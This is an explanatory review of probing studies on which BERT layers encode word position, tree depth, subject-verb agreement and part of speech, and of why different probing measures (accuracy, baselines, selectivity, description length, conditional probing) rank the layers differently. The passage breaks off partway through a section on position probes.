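# Which layers of BERT encode word order, tree depth, agreement and part of speech, and why probing studies disagree

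## BERT's layers and how a probe reads them

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. Its name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, and a Transformer is the type of neural network it uses. BERT represents each word of a text as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and revises those vectors in 12 or 24 successive steps called layers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported the best scores up to then on eleven language-processing tasks, and researchers soon began to study the model as well as use it.

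BERT's training text carried no grammatical labels, such as which words were nouns or which noun was the subject of which verb. From 2019 on, many researchers asked whether the vectors contain such information anyway and, if so, at which layer. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors of one layer at a time. They broadly agree that the vectors contain a good deal of grammatical information, but they disagree about which layers contain it. For example, some published studies locate part of speech near the bottom of the stack, and others locate it in the middle.

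### From text to layer 0

Before BERT processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. The tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Anyone studying words therefore has to choose which piece represents a split word. Devlin and colleagues used the first piece in their test on names. Every input begins with an artificial token, [CLS], short for "classification", and a separator token follows each sentence.

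For each token, BERT adds up three vectors. One belongs to the word piece, one to the segment (whether the token sits in the first or second of two texts in the same input), and one to the position:

$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{\text{piece}}(w_i) + E_{\text{segment}}(s_i) + E_{\text{position}}(i)$$

After a normalising step, this sum is the token's vector at layer 0, before any word has affected any other. It explicitly includes the token's position, which is necessary because a Transformer does not process words one after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the architecture in *Attention Is All You Need*, pointed out that it can use word order only if the input includes position information. They computed this information from sine and cosine waves, whereas BERT learns a separate vector for each position, up to 512.

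### What a layer does to a vector

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. In attention, the layer derives three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with $d_k$ the length of a key:

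$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

If the query of "are" matches the key of "keys" well, the new vector for "are" receives a large share of the value of "keys". Each layer of the smaller BERT runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned projections. A head can use words on both the left and the right, which is why BERT's name includes "bidirectional". Heads in OpenAI's GPT, a Transformer from the same year, could not use words to the right.

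The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is thus the only place where information passes between words.

Each part adds its output to its input, which is called a residual connection, and then normalises the sum, giving $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$. A layer therefore modifies the vector it receives rather than replacing it. Information that enters at layer 2 can still be present at layer 9 if nothing in between has overwritten it, so a probe that succeeds at layer 9 does not show where the information first appeared.

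### Training and versions

BERT learned its weights from two tasks. For the main task, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict each original token from the final layer's vector at that position. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random word, and left the other 10% unchanged. For example, "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stay the same. Because any visible word could be a random replacement, the model has to maintain a context-dependent vector for every token, including those it never has to predict.

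The other task was to predict whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the source, as it did half the time. The model predicted this from the final [CLS] vector and was right in 97 to 98% of cases. The [CLS] vector got no other direct training, and Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that it "is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", meaning further training on a particular task. Several of the layer studies use it without fine-tuning. The model was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, which it went through roughly 40 times.

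BERT originally came in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 attention heads per layer and 340 million parameters. Hugging Face's *BERT release* also lists uncased and cased versions. For the uncased versions, the developers lowercased the text and stripped the accents. A cased version "makes a difference between english and English", according to Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*. Each version is a separately trained model, so a result for layer 7 of BERT-base uncased may not hold for layer 7 of BERT-base cased. It may not hold for layer 7 of BERT-large either, which is also at a different relative height.

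### The probing procedure

The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a study of image-recognition networks. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, which take readings without changing what they measure.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay fixed, so nothing that the probe learns can alter the vectors.
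2. Run labelled sentences through it and store the vectors of one layer, either one per word or one per sentence.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector. The simplest kind is linear: it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from the vector $h$ and learns only $W$ and $b$.
4. Measure its accuracy on sentences that were not in its training set.
5. Repeat with a new classifier for each of the other layers, and compare.

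Probing studies call the layer with the highest probe score the best layer for that task. A linear probe that separates singular from plural on BERT-base has 1,538 trainable parameters, compared with 110 million in the model. Researchers hope that such a small classifier can only pick up information that is already explicit in the vectors.

In Alain and Bengio's image networks, probe scores improved at almost every layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But these probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to predict. BERT was never trained to predict grammatical labels, so a probe for them need not do best at the top layer. Its scores could rise and then fall, which is why it makes sense to search for a best layer.

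In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the probe as a function $g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$ that maps the layer-$l$ representation of a text $x$ to a prediction $\hat{z}$ of a property $z$. The notation is useful mainly because it shows that a probing score depends on the model, the model's training data, the classifier and the probe's labelled data. Belinkov also stresses that a high score shows a correlation between vectors and labels but does not establish that the model uses the information in its own predictions.

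### Four properties of one sentence

The table below uses the sentence "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" and treats the verb "are" as the root of its dependency tree. Every other word in the tree is attached to the one word that governs it. A word's depth is the number of steps from that word up to the root.

| Word | Position | Word depth | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 2 | determiner |
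| keys | 2 | 1 | noun, plural |
| to | 3 | 2 | preposition |
| the | 4 | 4 | determiner |
| cabinet | 5 | 3 | noun, singular |
| are | 6 | 0 | verb, plural |
| on | 7 | 1 | preposition |
| the | 8 | 3 | determiner |
| table | 9 | 2 | noun, singular |

Position is the simplest of the four properties, and BERT receives it as part of the input. Part of speech is often nearly as accessible, since "the" is a determiner wherever it appears. Context is needed to identify the part of speech of a word like "keys", which is a verb in "she keys in the code".

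The three instances of "the" have tree depths of 2, 4 and 3, but at layer 0 their vectors differ only in the position term. Any other difference must come from the surrounding words through attention. The depth labels also depend on how the tree is drawn. Here each noun hangs from its preposition; if the preposition hung from the noun, "cabinet" would have depth 2 instead of 3. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, studied both word depth and tree distance, the number of steps between two words in the tree. "Keys" and "are" are one step apart in the tree, though three words separate them in the sentence. Other researchers predict a different label, sentence tree depth, which is a single number for the whole sentence.

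The remaining property is agreement, the match in number between subject and verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of work on neural networks and grammar, presents agreement as a standard example of how sentences consist of "structures, not strings". A rule that copied the number of the last noun would produce "the keys to the cabinet is". In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested an older kind of network, which processes words in sequence, and found that its errors in predicting the verb's number rose gradually with each additional attractor.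 Researchers later used their sentences to test BERT.

### The SentEval tasks and the design of Jawahar and colleagues

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) measured several of these properties in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probing all 12 layers of BERT-base uncased with ten existing tasks. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced those tasks in *What you can cram into a single vector*, before BERT existed, to test any system that turns a sentence into one vector. The tasks are usually called the SentEval tasks, after the software that distributes them.

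| Task | What the classifier must predict | Commonest class (%) | Estimated ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six length bands | 20.0 | 100 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 chosen words occurs | 0.5 | 100 |
| Tree depth | depth of the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | 17.9 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | the sequence of phrases just below the sentence node | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| Bigram shift | whether two adjacent words have changed places | 50.0 | 98.0 |
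| Tense | present or past tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | singular or plural subject of the main clause | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| Object number | singular or plural direct object of the main clause | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | whether a different noun or verb has replaced the original | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 85.0 |

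Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all 5 to 28 words long. They come from the Toronto Book Corpus, which was part of BERT's training text, so BERT has probably already processed many of them, though without the labels. An automatic parser produced the grammatical labels, and it makes mistakes. The 84% ceiling for tree depth is the share of 200 sentences that the parser got right when one of the researchers checked them. A probe that scored above that would partly be reproducing the parser's errors.

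For most of their tests, Jawahar and colleagues probed the [CLS] vector at each layer. At layer 0 this vector is identical for every sentence, because its token, segment and position never vary, so any information it holds about the words must reach it through attention. In the word content task, the probe was right for 24.9% of sentences at layer 1, 65.0% at layer 2 and 69.8% at layer 4. These figures track the arrival at [CLS] of information about word identity that was in the words' own vectors from the start.

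Two of their tests use other vectors. For agreement, they masked the verb in sentences from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg and read the vector at its position. For chunks, which are short phrases such as "the cabinet", they combined the vectors of each phrase's first and last tokens. They mention similar preliminary results with BERT-large uncased but give no figures.

They also ran the ten tasks on a BERT with random weights as a baseline. In earlier tests by Conneau and colleagues, an untrained recurrent network scored 70.6% on bigram shift, while an average of ordinary word vectors, which contains no information about order, stayed at chance. Some of what a probe finds is therefore due to the architecture and the input rather than training. Sentence length is an extreme case in BERT. The trained model's score fell from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, where the untrained model still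 scored 90.9%.

Jawahar and colleagues concluded from the ten tasks that BERT has surface features in its lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, found the conclusion about semantic features surprising, because only one of the five semantic tasks (odd man out) has its best score at the final layer.

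### The usual summary

The *Primer* is a survey of more than 150 studies, and later papers tend to take their account of BERT's layers from it. Rogers and colleagues report wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. On the four properties, their summary comes to this:

- Information about linear word order is greatest in the lower layers and declines around layer 4 of BERT-base, while information about hierarchical structure increases. They credit this to work by Lin and colleagues from 2019.
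- Tree depth is easiest to reconstruct from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and layers 14 to 19 of BERT-large, according to Hewitt and Manning.
- Subject-verb agreement is best around layers 8 and 9. Here the credit goes to a 2019 study by Yoav Goldberg.
- The evidence on part of speech and chunks conflicts. Tenney and colleagues, also in 2019, placed basic syntactic information early in the network, and Jawahar and colleagues found chunks in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues, in the same year, got their best results for both part of speech and chunks from the middle layers, in BERT-base and BERT-large alike. Rogers and colleagues add that the three groups used different suites of probing tasks.

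## What it means to say that a layer holds information

Each claim in the *Primer* assigns a property to a layer, but the studies behind these claims computed different quantities. Some researchers score each layer by itself. Others subtract a baseline first, or give one probe all the layers and average over the ones it relies on. These methods can give different layers for the same model and labels, even if no one made a mistake.

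### Four calculations that name a layer

With $S(\ell)$ for the score of a probe trained on layer $\ell$ alone, the best layer is

$$\ell_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{\ell} S(\ell)$$

This is the right measure for someone who can use only one layer's vectors and wants the most accurate predictions from a given type of probe. But the score includes whatever the probe could have got from a network that had learned nothing. Subtracting the untrained baseline removes that part:

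$$G(\ell) = S_{\text{trained}}(\ell) - S_{\text{untrained}}(\ell)$$

Training the model raises the probe's score most at the layer where $G$ is largest. The untrained model's score can differ between layers, so subtracting it can change which layer scores highest. Some studies instead subtract the layer 0 score from every layer's score, which leaves the ranking of the layers unchanged.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, defined two measures for probes that read several layers at once. They reasoned that information about a word may be spread over several layers, where a single-layer probe would miss part of it. For the centre of gravity, they trained one probe on a weighted sum of all the layers' vectors for each token:

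$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

The probe learns the numbers $a$ and the scaling factor $\gamma$ along with its own weights. The softmax makes the mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ positive and makes them sum to one. The centre of gravity is then the average layer number under those weights:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

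It describes which layers a probe draws on when it can choose among all of them. For the expected layer, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes instead. One reads layer 0 only, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The difference between neighbouring probes, $\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$, is the improvement that comes with layer $\ell$, and

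$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out every example the probe can already label from layer 0. The result is roughly the average layer at which the remaining examples become predictable.

Here is an invented model with four layers, in which each of the calculations gives a different answer.

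| Layer | Trained score | Untrained score | Gain | Mixing weight | Score with all layers so far | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 0.05 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 80 | 62 | 18 | 0.10 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 86 | 65 | 21 | 0.30 | 88 | 8 |
| 3 | 88 | 66 | 22 | 0.40 | 90 | 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 58 | 26 | 0.15 | 90 | 0 |

The best layer is 3. The gain over the untrained model is largest at layer 4, because the untrained model's score drops more there than the trained model's. The centre of gravity is $0.10 + 2(0.30) + 3(0.40) + 4(0.15) = 2.5$. The expected layer is $(1 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 8 + 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 0)/30 = 1.4$, because two thirds of the improvement comes at layer 1. Depending on the measure, a paper could truthfully report that this model has the property "early" or "at the top".

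The gap between the last two measures also appears in the real model. On BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found the biggest improvements in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, but the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. They attribute this to a probe being able to guess many easy examples from shallow cues in early layers but needing later layers for the hard ones.

Both averages need some care. If a probe put half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 10, the centre of gravity would be 6, a layer the probe did not use. Adding a layer can also lower the score, which makes that layer's $\Delta$ term negative. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers only give the layers' order.

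*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) reports another difficulty with mixing weights. In a weighted sum, a layer with short vectors contributes little unless its weight is large. XLNet, a later relative of BERT, has far shorter vectors at layer 0 than at other layers, so a large weight on layer 0 may only compensate for their length. The problem is smaller for BERT, whose vectors are of similar length at every layer, although the paper warns that even minor differences might affect the result. Rescaling the vectors before mixing them reduces the problem.

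### Top constituents, with and without the baseline

The scores that Jawahar and colleagues published for the top constituents task show how comparison with an untrained baseline can change the interpretation of a result. The scores come from the [CLS] vector of BERT-base uncased. The untrained scores below are the trained scores minus the published gains.

| Layer | Trained (%) | Gain (points) | Untrained (%) |
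|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 9.0 | 54.6 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 18.3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 30.8 | 50.5 |
| 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 | 44.6 |
| 8 | 84.0 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| 9 | 83.1 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| 11 | 80.3 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| 12 | 76.5 | 37.2 | 39.3 |

The raw score peaks at layer 7, but the gain over an untrained BERT peaks at layers 9 and 10. This is because a BERT with random weights also gives a useful [CLS] vector for this task, and that vector gets worse with depth (last column). Between layers 7 and 10, the trained score falls by 2.4 points and the untrained score by 2.7, so the gain rises slightly.

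The exact peak matters little, since the difference between a gain of 39.5 and one of 39.8 is about 30 of the 10,000 test sentences. The curves differ more clearly in shape. Raw scores rise to layer 7 and then decline, while gains rise to layer 7 and stay nearly level until layer 11. The gains hold up because most of the decline in raw scores also occurs in a network that never learned any phrase structure. The decline is therefore weak evidence that BERT loses phrase structure in its upper layers. The estimated ceiling for the task, 84.0%, is also almost exactly the score at layers 7 and 8, so no layer had much room to do visibly better.

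### The objection from information theory

All these measures depend on a probe's score, and researchers often describe a higher score as "more information". In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued from three premises that this description cannot be right if taken literally.

The first premise is a definition. If probing measures how much information a representation $R$ contains about a label $T$, then the natural quantity is mutual information:

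$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of the vector. A real probe with predictions $q$ leaves uncertainty $H_q(T \mid R)$, which is never less than $H(T \mid R)$, so it gives a lower bound on the information: $I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however large it is, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes small.

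The second premise is that BERT is deterministic, so its vectors are a function of the sentence alone. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no function of an input can contain more information about a label than the input does.

The third premise is uniqueness: no two different sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, have exactly the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences, whereas the space of vectors is continuous, so an exact coincidence is very unlikely. If they are right, one could in principle reverse BERT and recover the sentence $S$ from its vectors. Applying the inequality in both directions then gives

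$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last quantities in the chain of inequalities are equal, so every quantity between them is equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does.

The same reasoning applies to the layers. BERT computes the vectors of each layer, $H^{(\ell)}$, entirely from those of the layer below, so

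$$I(T;H^{(0)}) \geq I(T;H^{(1)}) \geq \dots \geq I(T;H^{(L)})$$

If every layer represents each sentence uniquely, all layers have the same mutual information with any given property of the sentence. It is therefore false that "layer 7 has more information about phrase structure than layer 3" if "information" means mutual information and we consider the representation of the whole sentence. The same is true for any other property and any other pair of layers.

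*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supports the uniqueness premise for models in which each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. It proves that two different inputs to such a model have different vectors at the last token with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Because the vectors depend smoothly on the weights, two inputs have the same vector either for all weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them. Weights that separate any given pair are easy to construct, which rules out the first case. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, with no two inputs sharing a vector. The theorem does not cover BERT, which uses the words on both sides. The uncased versions of BERT also discard capital letters before layer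 0, so two sentences that differ only in capitals have the same vectors.

### Why one word's vector can still gain information

Most probes read only one of a sentence's vectors, and a single token's vector can gain information about the token's part of speech or grammatical role from one layer to the next. At layer 0, the vector for "love" in "greed can blind love" contains nothing about "greed" or "blind". From layer 1 on, attention makes it depend on those words too. The data-processing inequality limits it only to the information in all the layer-0 vectors together, which is more than its own layer-0 vector contained. The clearest case is the [CLS] vector, which is identical for every sentence at layer 0.

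This gain may already be complete at layer 1. Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under the uniqueness premise, one could also map a single token's vector back to its whole sentence. If the premise holds at layer 1, each vector there contains everything BERT will ever have about the sentence. Yet Jawahar and colleagues' probe for word content on [CLS] kept improving until layer 4, and their probe for top constituents until layer 7. On this view, they improved because the labels became easier to extract with a probe of limited size and limited training data. Researchers usually mean this when they say that a layer holds "more information".

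Even an experiment that Pimentel and colleagues designed to measure information partly measured how hard it was to extract. They trained large probes for part of speech on the output vectors of multilingual BERT in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In English, the labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe 0.39. But in Basque, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.29, and BERT did better in just five of the languages. A context-dependent vector that also determines the word cannot contain less information about its part of speech than a fixed vector for that word. The researchers attributed the negative results to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set.

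They acknowledged this and recommended that future work define ease of extraction properly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, went further and rejected the definition in the first premise. They noted that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information ignores the work of decryption. Similarly, a table that gave every sentence its own serial number would be as informative as BERT by this measure, but useless. They concluded that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead defines a version of mutual information for someone who learns from limited data. This version can increase when a network processes its input.

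The objection is therefore correct about mutual information, but it does little to weaken the layer studies if we read their claims as being about what a probe can extract. Each such claim then depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A small probe may succeed because the vectors make the label explicit, or because it has memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate the second possibility. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same in all contexts. "Cabinet" might always be a preposition. Nothing in language predicts such tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

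$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested the idea on ELMo, a model from 2018 with two recurrent layers above a layer of context-free word vectors. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 4.5.

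Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The linear probe was more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe uses it as a cue to part of speech. This is plausible, but selectivity alone does not establish that layer 2 encodes part of speech better. Selectivity rose because accuracy on the control task fell by 6 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while accuracy on the real task fell by 0.6. A probe can be more selective on a layer just because words are harder to identify there. Pimentel and colleagues object more generally that knowing a language involves much memorising, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

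### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure effort directly. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors of a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes one bit; at 0.99 it takes about 0.014 bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits used to send it.

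There are two ways to count that cost. In the online code, Alice sends the first few labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end of the data:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

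Here $m$ is the number of blocks, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{k-1}$ is the probe trained on everything before block $k$. The first block is 0.1% of the data and the last is half of it. A probe that learns from few examples makes the total short. The variational code charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\right]$$

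The KL term is the number of bits needed to get from a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agreed on in advance, $\alpha$, to the trained one, $\beta$. The remaining term is the number of bits needed to send the labels. The two codes produced similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo. With the variational code, the real tags took 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 103 at layer 2, so layer 1 was clearly better, whereas selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. The ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed. The probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Accuracy was also misleading at ELMo's word layer, where a probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The variational code still took fewer bits for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random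 ones (267).

Fayyaz and colleagues applied the online code to each layer of BERT-base. They report compression, which is the length of the labels without a probe divided by their description length:

$$c^{(\ell)} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L^{(\ell)}}$$

Fayyaz and colleagues used five tasks, including labelling dependencies and named entities but not part of speech. Compression started low, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the last. For dependency labels, the best layer compressed the data about 15-fold. Compression, which takes effort into account, therefore rises and falls across BERT's layers as accuracy does. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the final layers lose some linguistic information because they have to turn the vectors back into predictions of the original tokens. In ELECTRA, which learned to detect replaced words instead, more of the information was in the deeper layers.

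They also summarise each task with a "centre of gravity", but they replace the mixing weights in Tenney and colleagues' definition with each layer's compression and divide by the sum of the compressions. If compression is the same at every layer from 0 to 12, the result is exactly 6, so a value near 6 may mean that compression peaks in the middle layers or that it has no peak.

### Conditional probing

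A layer could discard the identity of words but still distinguish the noun "keys" from the verb "keys". An ordinary probe would score lower on this layer than on layer 0, because ambiguous words are fairly rare. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the layer's vector together with the layer-0 vector, and subtract the score of a probe trained on layer 0 alone. The difference measures only what the layer adds to layer 0, so the layer isn't penalized for information it has dropped.

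The theory behind this replaces the all-powerful reader of mutual information with a limited set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best function in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[r](y)\right]$$

The information that layer $\ell$ adds is the drop in this uncertainty when the probe gets that layer's vector as well as the layer-0 vector:

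$$A(\ell) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h^{(0)}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h^{(0)}, h^{(\ell)})$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function, this would be ordinary conditional mutual information. When $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing can create usable information, as decryption does.

Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo and RoBERTa-base, a retrained relative of BERT-base with the same number of layers. Under the ordinary comparison with layer 0, RoBERTa's part-of-speech information decayed in the later layers. Under the conditional measure, the part of that information not available at layer 0 persisted much deeper. The decay was in the part that the word's own vector already supplied. The conditional measure also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the results for named entities or sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues did not test BERT, and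 RoBERTa's training differed enough that their result is a reason to expect the same of BERT rather than evidence that it happens.

ELMo is the one model on which researchers have compared all these measures for part of speech:

| Measure on ELMo | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of the same probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
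| Description length, variational code (Voita and Titov) | 85 kbit | 103 kbit | 1 |
| Gain over layer 0 (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
| Information added to layer 0 (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

The last two rows use a different corpus and a coarser set of 17 tags. Layer 2 scores higher only on selectivity, but the gap between the layers is half as large on the conditional measure, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity accounted for part of it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a further refinement, in which the researcher chooses a baseline to suit the question and adds a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input allows.

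### Predicting the vectors from the grammar

A probe's score shows how well one can recover a property, but not how much of the vector has to do with it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that starts from known features of a word and tries to reconstruct the model's vector for it. Its error is the share of the variance that remains unexplained:

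$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

They fit the regression with all the features, remove one group, fit it again and record how much the error increases. The increase measures what that group contributes beyond the other groups. It also puts different properties on a common scale, unlike probe accuracy, where 95% on a two-way choice can't be compared with 70% on a choice among forty labels.

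Shen and colleagues compared syntactic features with lexical ones (fastText vectors) on BERT-base uncased. Removing the lexical features consistently increased the error more. Removing the syntactic features also increased it, even with the lexical features still present, so BERT's vectors vary with syntax in ways that word identity does not explain. The ranking of the two groups is less certain than this finding because, as the researchers note, a group's contribution depends on how many dimensions it has and how rich they are. Their syntactic group also includes word position and sentence length along with part of speech, dependency label and tree depth, so it combines linear order with hierarchy, which researchers try to separate in the debate about BERT's layers.

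Their results on speech models show how much the two directions can differ. In the top layers of a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds well above the baseline. But removing the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction, because those layers varied almost entirely with the speaker.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

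Belinkov warns that a good score does not establish that the model uses the information, and this applies to all of these measures. The next layer applies its own query, key and value projections to a vector, while a probe learns its weights independently of them. Suppose one direction in the vectors of layer 9 separates singular from plural subjects, but every later weight ignores that direction. A probe would find the distinction easily and the description length would be short, yet BERT's predictions would be the same without that direction. Residual connections make this a realistic possibility.

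BERT might also rely on a property in a form that a linear probe cannot read, which is why Tenney and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. Shen and colleagues state that the encoding probe has the same limitation, since it too only measures associations. To find out whether BERT uses a property, researchers have to change the vectors, for example by removing the directions that a probe relies on, and check whether BERT's own predictions change. They have done this for the subject's grammatical number, checking whether the predicted verb form changes.

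## Linear word order

Studies of BERT use "word order" to mean three things. The first is a word's position, such as "cabinet" being the fifth word of "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". The second is the difference between an intact sentence and one with two neighbouring words swapped, such as "the keys the to cabinet are on the table". The third is what the order means, such as the onion doing the chopping in "the onion chopped the chef". In BERT-base, probes recover position best from the bottom three layers. They detect swapped words best from the upper half of the layers, and they identify unexpected subjects and objects reliably only after the middle layers. The common claim that BERT discards word order from about layer 4 comes from an experiment that tested only position.

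### The position of a token

In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained perceptrons, which are single-layer classifiers, to decide from one token vector whether that token was the $n$th in its sentence. They trained one for each layer of BERT-base uncased and each position $n$ from 2 to 9, leaving out position 1 because it always holds [CLS]. Position 2 is therefore the first word piece of the sentence itself. They used about 21,000 Wall Street Journal sentences for training and 3,000 for testing, all 10 to 30 tokens long and taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English.

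At test time the perceptron scored every token in a sentence, and its answer was the token with the highest score:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \; \sigma\!\left(w_n^{T} h_i^{(\ell)} + b_n\right)$$

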